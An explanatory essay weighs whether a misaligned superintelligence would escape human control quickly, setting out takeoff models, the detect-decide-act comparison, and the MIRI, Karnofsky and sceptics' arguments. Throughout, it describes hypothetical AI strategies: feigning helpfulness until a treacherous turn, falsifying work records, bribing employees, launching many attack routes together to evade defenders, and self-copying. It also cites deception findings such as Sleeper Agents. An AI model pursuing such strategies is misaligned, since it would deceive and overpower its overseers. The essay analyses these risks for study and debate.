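# Would a superintelligent AI defeat human control quickly? The argument from machine speed

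## The question and the argument in outline

A superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A misaligned superintelligence would pursue such goals with better planning, persuasion and engineering than any person could manage. Many writers on AI risk hold that people would lose control of such a system quickly, because machines think and develop faster than human institutions can change. Critics reply that no system has shown the powers this argument assumes. Others expect people to lose control gradually, over years, perhaps without any contest.

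Human control here means people's ability to notice what an AI is doing, decide whether to allow it, and stop or change it. An AI can make serious mistakes and still be under control, as long as people can see and correct them. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review of the evidence, concluded that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control and that there was too little evidence to say when or how they might, Computer Weekly reported in February 2026. Models have become much more capable since then.

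The question is how quickly human control would fail if developers built a misaligned superintelligence. Whether they will build one is a separate dispute. Someone could think misalignment very unlikely or nearly certain and, in either case, believe that control would fail within days or only after decades if it occurred.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Here, a fast takeoff takes days to weeks and a slow one takes years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, reason that a slow takeoff would leave time for much more safety work. They conclude that people should push for a slow takeoff where they can, but aim today's safety research mainly at fast ones, because less work will get done before a fast takeoff and each addition will therefore matter more.

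### From Good to Bostrom

The argument is usually traced to the British statistician I. J. Good, who developed it over several years. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, so the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. Good (1962) then imagined educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it for a larger and more economical successor. This time he predicted an explosive development in science as a whole.

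The best-known version came four years later. Good (1966), in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". That term now means AI speeding up AI progress so much that years of advances happen in months or less. The passage gives no timetable and does not describe how the machine would overpower people. Good added only the proviso that the machine should be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge thought that Good had left out the worst consequences. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, objected that people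 could no more use such a machine as a tool than a rabbit or a chimpanzee can use a person as one.

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had meanwhile made an argument from speed alone, which requires neither superintelligence nor an intelligence explosion. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) pointed out that machines can do a task faster than people without being more intelligent. People may then understand what a machine is doing only long after it has finished, when their criticism is useless. Wiener attributed the danger to two partners working on different time scales, which "do not gear together without serious difficulties".

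The philosopher Nick Bostrom joined these strands in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom's account of takeoff starts from a simple relation, which Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to the chapter, *Superintelligence 6*, sets out:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first human researchers supply nearly all the effort. Past a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each gain in intelligence increases the effort that goes into the next one.

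In Bostrom's numerical example, outside effort, held at a constant level *c*, doubles a system's capability *I* every 18 months, while recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to *I*. Growth then follows d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. Once the system adds effort equal to its own capability, growth follows d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. From the crossover, where *I* equals *c*, the next doubling takes about 7.5 months. Even on this explosive curve, capability takes just under 18 months from the crossover to grow a thousandfold. But the growth is very uneven. The last tenfold rise, from 100 to 1,000 times the starting level, takes about a week, so an observer could watch the process for more than a year and still have almost no time at the end.

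Bostrom's own time bands differ from those used here. A fast takeoff took minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff likely and did not exclude a slow one. As *Superintelligence 6* reconstructs the reasoning, in ten steps, its conclusion is that human-level AI would probably become superintelligent "within minutes to years". That is a very wide range. Years might be enough for legislation and for several rounds of testing, whereas minutes would leave people with only the defences they had already built. (Grace, for what it is worth, did not think the argument held.)

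Bostrom then considered whether a fast takeoff would give the leading project a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder override all opposition. He estimated that the leader was one to sixty months ahead of the follower in six twentieth-century technology races between the superpowers, including those for the fission bomb and the first satellites. A takeoff of days would be shorter than almost any of these gaps, so the first project would finish before its nearest rival had begun. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, an essay that disputes the fast takeoff, gives another reason speed matters to the argument: with only days or hours, existing technologies and institutions would have effectively no time to impede the system's growth.

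### Four kinds of speed

The phrase "machines evolve faster than social structures" can mean several things, and an argument that switches between these meanings will look stronger than it is. *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a 2024 wiki entry by the research group AI Impacts, separates four of them.

AI systems will probably work much faster than the people they replace. This speed of action depends on speed of thought, the amount of reasoning a system completes in a given time compared with a human. Speed matters most once an AI is already working against its overseers, because it might then finish a plan while they are still reading the first alert.

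New AI systems may also arrive faster than earlier technologies of similar importance did. Good and Bostrom were mainly concerned with this pace of development. It supports the claim that people would be unprepared for a superintelligence, with laws and safety tests designed for models several generations older. But it isn't evidence of how fast the finished system could act on the world.

Another kind of speed is how fast AI produces other technologies. AI Impacts gives weapons as the example, and Good's explosive development in science also belongs here. An argument about control depends on this kind of speed if the AI begins as software and has to acquire physical means, such as new machines or weapons, but not if the AI could reach its goal with the computers, money and people already available.

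Lastly, technology may change society faster than it used to. AI Impacts argues that people need time to make choices that are better than random, and that they stay safe largely by noticing small problems and adjusting course before those problems grow. If events move too fast for that, people lose control even if no AI system has done anything hostile. Those who expect a gradual loss of control rely mainly on this concern that institutions may not keep up with rapid social change.

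The speed at which AI improves can differ from the speed at which it works. A company might release a stronger model every month, each working at a human pace, and a very fast system might run for ten years without improving. So a run of broken benchmark records is evidence that AI is developing quickly, but only weak evidence that any AI could seize a power grid before its operators reacted.

### The argument in steps

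With the kinds of speed kept apart, the argument for a quick loss of control runs as follows.

1. A misaligned superintelligence exists.
2. It thinks, or improves, much faster than people respond.
3. It has, or can get, the system access it needs: the computers, accounts, money, machines and people through which an AI can act.
4. People cannot prepare well enough beforehand, or speed up their response enough, to make up the difference.
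5. Therefore human control fails quickly.

Most popular versions of the argument state the premise about speed and leave the other premises unstated. Speed alone establishes very little. Suppose a system thinks a million times faster than a person, but runs on a computer with no connection to anything, and its operators read its output once a week. Between readings it completes about 19,000 years of thought but changes nothing outside the computer. It endangers the operators only if it can find a way out or write something that persuades them to act for it, and both conditions concern its access to the outside world.

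Bostrom's argument has a separate premise about the ability to take control. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, labels it "Superpower": even at an early stage, the system is intelligent enough and physically able to take control of everything on the planet that it could use, including people. A reader can accept everything Bostrom wrote about the pace of takeoff and still reject this premise. Its defenders answer that a superintelligence would be very good at gaining access it did not start with. That may be right, but it is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

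The premise about preparation is just as easy to overlook. People who cannot respond in time may still have arranged a response in advance. A fuse, for example, cuts off a current far faster than an electrician could, because an engineer decided years earlier that it should. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some remedies, including improvements to slow-moving institutions, are feasible only if people work on them before the explosion starts. The argument from speed is therefore weaker if people can see superintelligence coming long in advance and use the time to prepare, even if the eventual system is extremely fast.

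Misalignment also matters, although the question assumes it. Many machines already act faster than anyone can supervise, and most of them do roughly what their owners want. Wiener warned in 1960 that people who start a process too fast and irrevocable to interrupt should be sure they have given it the purpose they really want.

### What "quickly" means

A bare number of days cannot settle whether control fails. A week is a long time for an engineer who can switch off a server and a very short one for a parliament. What counts is a comparison between the AI's pace and the response time of the people concerned, that is, the time they need to detect a problem, decide what to do and carry it out. Control fails when

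time for the AI to reach an irreversible position < time to detect + time to decide + time to act

Both clocks start when the AI takes its first step towards an irreversible position, which may be well before anyone notices. A position is irreversible if people can no longer stop or change the system by any means they have. It could be a decisive strategic advantage, or something more modest, such as copies of the AI running on too many computers for people to find them all.

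Suppose an AI needs ten days to escape its operators' control. The operators take six days to notice odd network traffic, three to agree on a shutdown and two to complete it at every site, so they finish a day too late, although nobody was especially slow. If an automatic alarm cuts detection to one day and the AI's speed stays the same, the operators finish on day six and keep control.

The same calculation applies to stopping a car. Wiener used the example of a driver whose car has already hit the wall by the time the driver can react and stop it, and AI Impacts uses stopping distances to show that even perfect brakes are not enough if the human has no time to react. According to British Highway Code figures reproduced by Driving Theory 4 All, a car at 70 miles per hour travels 21 metres while the driver reacts and 75 metres while braking, 96 metres in all. It would therefore hit an obstacle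 90 metres away even with an alert driver and sound brakes. At 20 miles per hour the two distances are 6 metres each. Because braking takes up most of the distance at the higher speed, faster reflexes help little. Faster decisions would likewise do little for an institution that decides within an hour but needs a month to carry out the decision.

The published figures also omit the distance a car covers before the driver realises the need to brake. Oxfordshire County Council's *Don't drive too close* counts thinking distance only from that moment, so any distance covered earlier, in fog or while the driver looks at a phone, comes on top of the 96 metres. With an AI, this earlier stage may be the longest, because a misaligned superintelligence would have reason to conceal what it was doing until concealment no longer mattered. A working off switch would not help people who did not know they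 should press it. Wiener compared people in this situation to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who may have sound muscles but cannot stand up because no signal reports where the limbs are.

The comparison also applies when events take years. An AI that needs two years to reach an irreversible position still defeats a response that takes three. Machine speed makes that outcome more likely by shortening the time the AI needs, but slow detection or a long political dispute can produce it even if the AI acts slowly.

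## The case that human control would fail quickly

The case for a quick failure rests on machine speed and two further claims, that a superintelligence would obtain whatever access it lacked and that people would discover the conflict only when it was nearly over. The best-known advocates are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit research group in California. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) presents the case and predicts human extinction as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Yudkowsky and Soares published a book-length version later that year.

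*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) places this view within a broader "extinction doctrine". Some adherents of that doctrine expect a single system to take over suddenly after a period of apparent cooperation, which is the scenario considered here. Others expect people to hand over control gradually.

### Hiding until resistance would fail

A system is more likely to reach almost any goal if it keeps running, keeps that goal and has more resources. MIRI therefore expects a misaligned superintelligence to treat shutdown and retraining as obstacles. It would not need to hate people or fear death to do so. The chess program Stockfish takes its opponent's pieces because taking them helps it win, and people who can switch an AI off or build a rival to it are similarly obstacles to its goal.

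An AI that resisted openly while people could still stop it would lose any later chance to succeed. Suppose an open attempt would succeed 10% of the time today and 90% of the time after another year of deployment. Waiting is then the better plan unless the chance that the developers retrain or replace the system during that year is about 89% or more. While it waits, its best course is to be useful. MIRI predicts that it would "make itself indispensable or undetectable until it can strike decisively". Bostrom called this switch from being useful to attacking the treacherous turn.

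In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts an AI as attempting a takeover only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to one. Carlsmith also assumes that the choice is rational, so the AI must see a realistic chance of success. Weak systems would then have no reason to try, and their failure to try is little evidence of what stronger ones would do.

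Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, described an extreme version of this idea in a July 2025 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He said that in many ways the best strategy for such an AI is to wait, and to be as helpful and honest as possible in the meantime. People would put it in charge of more and more, and would themselves make it more capable. By the time it acted, it might be writing nearly everyone's code. Karnofsky thought this would leave worried researchers in "an almost impossible position", because they might have some suspicious signs from inside the model but no bad behaviour to point to.

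If the AI waits like this, only the visible part of the loss of control is quick. The AI could prepare for years before an open contest that might last a few days.

But hiding for years would be hard, because every copy would have to keep up the pretence through every test, including tests that the system cannot tell apart from real opportunities. An AI that expects its developers to replace it next month also has a reason to act now, even at poor odds. A failed attempt would be a warning shot, a visible and survivable incident that alerts people to the larger danger. Karnofsky had earlier predicted some incidents of this kind, with AI systems trying to steal, lie or exploit security holes, but doubted that they would make the world stop using AI. He compared the situation to revolutions, which have warning signs but start rather suddenly, once people see a chance of winning together.

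### How people would look to a much faster mind

Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* (2008) puts humans in the position of the AI. Aliens running our universe as a simulation send messages by making stars flicker at one bit a second, with a new instalment every ten years. Scientists on Earth have ample time to work out the aliens' physics and, much later, their psychology. They pretend to be stupid, talk the aliens into giving them internet access, and send instructions to alien laboratories. They then pay an alien to mix some vials, which produces machines that can build better machines. Half a billion years pass on Earth between the first conversation and the end, but only three days pass for the aliens, who suspect nothing.

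That is a speed ratio of about 60 billion to one. At a ratio of 10,000, which MIRI uses as its lower bound for a superintelligence, three days would give the faster side 82 years, still long enough to plan very carefully. Yudkowsky also made the aliens rather dim and gave the humans somebody on the outside to mix the vials, so the humans have superior intelligence and access as well as speed. His main point was that even Einstein drew far less from observations than a better reasoner could. The story shows what a large difference in speed would be like, but it isn't evidence that such a difference will arise.

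Other advocates use footage of people on a station platform, slowed about a hundredfold so that they hardly seem to move. The advocates then ask viewers to imagine a machine that thinks ten million times faster than a person, roughly the ratio between the switching speed of transistors and the firing rate of neurons. Such a machine would do ten million years of thinking in one year, and people would seem as motionless as plants to it. Much smaller ratios would still defeat an ordinary emergency procedure. If an engineer needs ten minutes to reach someone with the authority to cut the power, a system running at 10,000 times human speed has the equivalent of 69 days to think.

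The film doesn't show what the machine could do with all that time. Thinking faster than humans would not alone let it defeat their control, because it would also need the means to act.

MIRI argues that a superintelligence would, at a minimum, be like a small nation of brilliant scientists working around the clock at 10,000 times human speed. They would make two hundred years of scientific progress each week and defeat humanity with better technology, as a modern army would defeat one from the eleventh century. Strictly, though, the two hundred years are years of thought. MIRI concedes that new technology needs testing, and that a car a hundred times faster would not let anyone shop for groceries a hundred times faster.

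MIRI replies that fast thinkers would work as the designers of space probes do, planning carefully, using simulations and running few physical tests. They would also favour very small machines or engineered microorganisms, which can run experiments and multiply quickly. MIRI suggests that once self-replicating machinery was spreading, its waste heat and emissions could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, and human control would have failed well before then.

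In November 2025, Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a broader version of the argument from speed. Aguirre's *Control Inversion* asks readers to imagine a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, so that more than two weeks pass for the staff while the chief executive sleeps for eight hours. As Jack Clark of Anthropic retells it in *Import AI 435* (2025), the staff mean well, but they cannot keep waiting for someone so slow and so rarely available. They find bureaucratic ways around the chief executive and gradually take over decisions. Clark found this "quite persuasive". The staff need no hidden plan, so the comparison gives a reason to expect trouble even from AI systems that are not planning to turn against people.

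*Control Inversion* argues that meaningful human control of a superintelligence is essentially unattainable. Such control would require people to be able to understand the system, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. People would be pitted against a system that is faster and better at strategy than they are, and even a well-aligned one would think too fast and too deeply for them to supervise it meaningfully. Commercial competition would also weaken any safeguards.

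This is a demanding standard. *The Problem* quotes Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher, who said in 2024 that "we don't understand how neural networks work". If control requires understanding, people arguably lacked full control of AI already, though they could still switch those systems off. Control that requires all five abilities can therefore fail very early and with little consequence. A quick and irreversible loss of control requires that people lose the power to stop or change the system, and speed matters far more to that loss than complexity does.

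### One route is enough

In Bostrom's account of a takeover, the AI has a set of "cognitive superpowers". As Karnofsky summarises them, the AI can do research that makes it far more capable, hack into software across the world, manipulate people and quickly make a lot of money. It can develop weapons that are cheap to build but can overpower armies. It also plans well enough never to begin an attempt that people could detect and stop. Several of these abilities offer different ways to get access. An AI that cannot break into a company's computers might persuade or pay an employee to let it in.

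The AI also has the attacker's usual advantage. MIRI says it could prepare and attempt many approaches at the same time, only one of which would have to work, while the defenders would have to block them all. With *n* independent routes, each of which succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If there are 50 routes and the defenders stop each one 95% of the time, the AI has about a 92% chance of getting through. The defenders would need to stop each route 99.9% of the time to reduce that to about 5%. They would also have to know about all 50, and MIRI thinks people could list a hundred new lines of attack and still miss most of them.

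However, the routes are unlikely to be independent. Cutting the power to a data centre stops the hacking, the blackmail and the share trading all at once. The formula also treats a failed attempt as free. Suppose instead that the AI tries one route after another, each with a 5% chance of success, and that each failure has an even chance of exposing it and ending the matter. Writing *q* for the chance of exposure, its overall chance of success is

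*p* ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*) = 0.05 ÷ 0.525 ≈ 10%

The AI can avoid this problem by launching its attempts together, as MIRI envisions, so that no failure warns the defenders in time. But fifty plots in preparation are harder to hide than one, so trying many routes conflicts to some extent with hiding. The AI's odds of success therefore depend on how good the defenders are at noticing its plots.

### Does anyone have to name the route?

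A weak chess player can be sure of losing to Stockfish without being able to predict any of its moves. Someone who could predict them all would play as well as Stockfish. MIRI quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks people to think of the world as a larger chess board on which machines may some day make better moves than people do. Advocates conclude that nobody needs to prove a particular takeover scenario. They also find that scenarios mislead listeners. Someone who hears one about a stolen password, for example, thinks of a better password and stops worrying.

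Less extreme writers make a similar argument. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls the deployment of power-seeking AI with general human-level abilities an unacceptable risk "even if we can't identify specific paths" to power, on the grounds that highly intelligent agents should be very effective at achieving their goals. It also sketches some possible paths, including AI-developed weapons.

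The chess comparison supports a narrower claim than this. People trust the prediction that Stockfish will win because it has won a great many games from the normal starting position. But a player with only a king left cannot checkmate anyone, however skilled they are. Going from "far more intelligent" to "certain to win" therefore assumes that the AI starts in a winnable position, meaning that it can use its initial access to reach a position people cannot reverse. MIRI accepts this in the extreme case, agreeing that an AI buried deep underground, with no network connection or human contact, would harm nobody. MIRI adds that such an AI would also be useless. Developers build AI to affect the world, so they are giving it the access it needs to do so.

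The claim that a superintelligent AI "would find a way" around human control is unfalsifiable if its defender will not name any level of access, period of time or defence with which the AI would fail. The defender can then dismiss every proposed safeguard by saying that a superintelligence would think of something. Stating those limits turns the claim into an ordinary prediction, such as that a system of a certain ability, with an internet connection and a month to work, will place copies of itself beyond its operators' reach. Researchers can test weaker forms of that prediction on weaker systems in closed environments.

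Good behaviour tells us very little about whether an AI is loyal, because a disloyal AI that is waiting to act would pass the same tests as a loyal one. MIRI says that no amount of behavioural testing in toy environments can settle whether an AI is loyal. For the same reason, good behaviour is not evidence that the AI is plotting.

MIRI's theory predicts that the first systems to plot against their evaluators will be bad at it, and MIRI gives examples from 2024. In Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment, researchers trained a model with secret instructions, and it kept them secret and reasoned incompetently about when to lie to its evaluators. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported similar findings for OpenAI's o1-preview. Because Anthropic's researchers had planted the instructions, their result is better evidence that models can deceive than that they will start to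 do so unprompted. Still, if a long series of increasingly capable models had shown no clumsy deception, that would have been evidence against MIRI's view.

Advocates also describe what would make them less worried. MIRI would accept a scientific consensus that people can build superintelligence without destroying themselves. It can also imagine a theory that reliably predicts an AI's behaviour in deployment from its behaviour in training, but thinks the theory could be fully tested only when the AI had a real chance to seize power. *Control Inversion* allows that control might be possible if developers used formally verified systems, which are mathematically proven to have certain properties, took extreme care and expanded the systems' capabilities gradually. These are conditions for keeping control at all, and they leave open what evidence would show that control would fail slowly instead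 of quickly.

*The Problem* claims that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. A critic on LessWrong replied that this had been false of chess, Go, mathematics, essay writing and programming. A defender agreed that the passage was hyperbolic and suggested saying that people usually cannot compete "within just a handful of years". The correction matters because, if AI stays near the human level for several years, people can use it to strengthen their defences and do safety research. The critic judged that a three-year window of this kind would make a takeover about a third as likely.

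Another defender denied that gradual progress would solve the problem. People raising a dragon in a city can practise on it while it is small, but what they learn must work the first time on an adult that can burn down the city, whether the dragon takes a day or ten years to grow up. A critic replied that this shows that the lessons might fail to carry over, but not that they probably would. A machine built in America, the critic noted, usually works in Australia. The defender replied that if two dozen things change between the safe stage and the dangerous one, early experience might reveal half of them and foresight might catch half of the rest, but the remainder could still be fatal.

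This part of the disagreement can be partly measured, though a sudden jump in AI ability would leave little time to do so. The critic's example was reward hacking, in which an AI exploits flaws in the way people score its work. If remedies worked well while developers slowly scaled models up to the point where they could replace AI researchers, the critic expected the remedies to keep working through another tenfold increase in effective computing power. MIRI's view would be supported if remedies kept failing at each new level, and weakened if they kept working.

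### The argument from numbers

Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AIs could defeat humanity because there could be so many of them, even if none is superintelligent or modifies itself. It assumes only that each system can do roughly what a skilled person can do at a computer. It also simply assumes that the systems want to overthrow humanity and that they cooperate.

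Training an AI system takes far more computation than running it, so whoever trains the first human-level system will already own enough hardware to run a very large number of copies. Karnofsky took the figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates how much computation such a system would need, and assumed that it arrives around 2036. Training takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations, and one copy working at human level uses 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Then

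10<sup>30</sup> ÷ 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of work ≈ 300 million years

The computing power used to create the system could therefore run about 300 million copies of it for a year. That is over a thousand times the workforce of Intel or Google, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers, and their number might reach the billions.

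The result is proportional to the cost of training and inversely proportional to the cost of running a copy, and both inputs were guesses:

| Operations to train | Operations per second to run | Copies running for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>30</sup> (Karnofsky's figures) | 10<sup>14</sup> | about 300 million |
| 10<sup>30</sup> | 10<sup>15</sup> | about 30 million |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 10<sup>14</sup> | about 32,000 |

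The figure of 10<sup>14</sup> for the compute needed to run the AI was about a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. The training figure was about ten times the compute that Cotra's central estimate had available by 2036. Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions would together give an even larger number, but at a later date. In the last row, human-level AI takes little compute to train, and the estimate is ten thousand times smaller. A company with 32,000 tireless expert employees would be formidable, but it would not rival the population of a large country.

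The amount of computation used in training is a proxy for how much hardware the developer has. If the run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations took three months, the same machines could run about 127,000 copies at once for as long as the company left them on. A company that trained its model on a small part of its hardware could run many more. The number would be lower if the system had to reason at length to match a human expert, because each copy would need more computation.

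The same arithmetic applies to MIRI's nation of fast scientists, because running minds faster and running more of them both take computation. If a mind running at 10,000 times human speed needs 10,000 times as much computation, Karnofsky's 10<sup>30</sup> operations would support about 32,000 such minds for a year, roughly the population of a small nation. With 10<sup>26</sup> operations, there would be about three. More efficient software would raise both numbers, and Karnofsky expects the copies to work on improving it, though the basic argument does not depend on this.

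Karnofsky grants that even if there were many copies, people could shut down most of them by attacking a few concentrations of servers. In his scenario they therefore need a "headquarters", meaning property where they can run computers and build equipment safely. They might recruit human allies through promises, bribes or blackmail, and have them rent the buildings. They might instead stay on their developer's servers and falsify the records to make it look as if they were doing their assigned work. If AI systems already operated many military drones, they might defend a piece of territory openly, or make a deal with a government.

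Karnofsky thinks that keeping the number of copies small would not remove the danger. A single escaped AI could break into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, then earn money and rent the computing power that cautious people had left unused.

Karnofsky gives no timeline for any of this. The copies would exist almost at once, because the hardware would already be there, but spreading through the economy and securing a headquarters could take much longer. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that the AIs cooperate. Copies of one model might well share a goal, but systems from rival companies might not, and some of them would be working for the defenders. In the 80,000 Hours interview three years later, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would lie in getting AIs at different companies to coordinate. But Karnofsky still thought people would be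 in a great deal of trouble if almost all of the AIs were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

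## The case that the argument assumes the powers it needs

Advocates of the argument define a superintelligence by how well it thinks, but a few steps later they also give it money, computers, human helpers and the ability to rewrite itself. Sceptics begin by asking how the system got these. If the meaning of "superintelligent" has expanded to include them, the argument assumes the powers it needed to establish.

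A superintelligence will by definition be very good at breaking into computers, persuading people and designing AI systems, because these are all cognitive tasks. But the definition does not guarantee that it will have a password, a bank account or a flaw to exploit in any particular network. Nor does it guarantee what self-modification requires. An AI that is skilled at AI research may still lack permission to change its own code or weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) or the computers needed to train a successor, and more research may not bring the large gains it is supposed to bring.

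The objection is strongest against popular versions of the argument, which mention only speed. It is weaker against Bostrom, who includes a separate premise that the system can take control, and against MIRI, which argues that developers will give an AI access because it would be useless to them without any. Both state these premises explicitly, so a sceptic has to show that they lack support.

In the talk *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People* (2016), the programmer Maciej Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking, despite his brilliance, could not have put an unwilling cat into a carrier. An AI on a server has no body and would have to talk people into doing what it wants. But Hawking could have asked someone else to catch the cat, which is roughly what advocates expect an AI to do. Katja Grace, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), objected that the same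 reasoning would apply to corporations, which already outperform any individual at many tasks and pursue goals that differ from society's, yet have not taken over the world. The comparison is imperfect because corporations consist of people who think at human speed, but it shows that superior ability and the wrong goals are not enough by themselves to take over the world.

### Capability and power

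The fullest statement of the sceptics' case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor wrote for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their examples of normal technology include electricity and the internet, so the label does not imply that AI is unimportant. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they later clarified that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

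Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and hold that power matters here and intelligence does not. The Ezra Klein Show later used this distinction as the title of an interview with Narayanan, *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026). People today differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can change the planet's climate because they have accumulated knowledge and tools. But this history also supports the other side, because thinking produced much of that knowledge and many of those tools, and an AI would start with the written record of them, though not with the factories.

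On this account, growing capability first gives AI systems more power, and that power then leads to a loss of control. Advocates of the superintelligence view doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they concentrate on alignment, which tries to ensure that a powerful system does not act against people. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think people can prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power.

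Technology spreads slowly. A new AI method has to become a product, and organisations then have to change how they work to use it. Factory owners gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until they redesigned their factories around production lines. Where mistakes can cause serious harm, even learning is slow. The program AlphaZero reached a superhuman level at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because nobody could safely run them at full scale on public roads.

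Another reason is that an AI system gets more access only after it has proved reliable with less. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anybody puts it in charge of a factory. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as a basic feature of how organisations adopt technology. They also argue that people can control an AI without either approving its every action or trusting it completely. Organisations can audit it, monitor it for unusual behaviour, give it only the permissions its task requires, make its actions reversible and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that people are slow, but think speed matters in few real tasks. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build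 narrow automatic tools for the fast part while people keep control of the whole.

The most radical claim in "AI as Normal Technology" is that there is no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who have AI to help them. If so, a superintelligence as usually described could never exist. But the claim assumes that the AI helps. If people's most capable systems all shared a misaligned goal, people would have to defend themselves with weaker ones.

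Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters more here, because an AI without access might have to persuade somebody to grant it. They point out that published tests of AI persuasion asked subjects to give up very little, at most something like donating a £20 bonus to charity. *ai is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, disputes both predictions. Even if the prediction about persuasion is correct, it doesn't cover an employee who takes a bribe to copy some files and may believe that the deal is in their own interest.

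Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that a clumsy AI would not get far, but their answer to a patient one is much weaker. An AI that behaves well until people could no longer stop it will pass the early tests and be given access as a result. They call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. They expect better AI to improve the detection of deception as well as deception itself, and they note that defenders can examine the inside of the system they are testing. Requiring AI to earn access is a real safeguard if those methods work, but otherwise it is how a misaligned AI would acquire power. They also leave out military AI, which they think needs its own analysis, so they do not address the organisations that might give AI systems direct control of weapons.

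Slow adoption also limits only the access that people choose to grant. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in May 2026, in the newsletter they named after the essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker can do harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same is true of an AI that breaks into a computer on its own initiative.

### How the authors have revised the case

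In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended the framework as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity makes AI's future effects unlike those of the past. The example was recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research, a possibility Narayanan took seriously without "particularly losing sleep over it". Narayanan also acknowledged that AI was advancing very rapidly in software engineering and in AI research itself, and that AI researchers were the first to face the question of how to adapt. This is a difficulty for an argument based on slow adoption, because a misaligned system inside an AI company would not have to wait for hospitals or insurers to start using it.

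By November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expected AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, and announced a new organisation whose work would include measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. They still hold that the speed of human and organisational change limits how fast society is transformed, and say that many AI chief executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, assume a superintelligence would simply obliterate such bottlenecks. But they now say that institutions need serious reform, and that resilience, the ability to cope with unexpected shocks, must become central to managing AI risks.

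The phrase "unless and until" limits what the original case can show. The history of electricity is decent evidence about how a useful technology spreads while people direct its use, but much weaker evidence about a system that can direct itself and is trying to spread.

### Luuk's six conditions

Hendrik Luuk, a researcher at Pfizer and the University of Tartu, has turned the complaint about hidden assumptions into a list that both sides can check. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, separates three things that discussions of superintelligence tend to run together:

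- Intelligence is how efficiently a system picks out hypotheses that prove correct, given fixed knowledge and computing power.
- Knowledge is what it can find out without running experiments or breaking into anything.
- Control is the set of actions it can carry out with its current permissions, tools and physical access.

In Luuk's formula for real-world impact every term includes control, so an AI with none has no effect however clever it is.

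Luuk uses Archimedes as an example of intelligence without knowledge. Archimedes was probably as gifted as Einstein but could not have discovered relativity, because he lacked algebraic notation, centuries of planetary observations and the experiments that prompted the theory. The opposite case is a ruler of ordinary ability who inherits an autocratic state and does enormous harm with it. This second example should worry sceptics as well as comfort them, because an AI that people put in charge of enough machinery could do great damage without being superintelligent.

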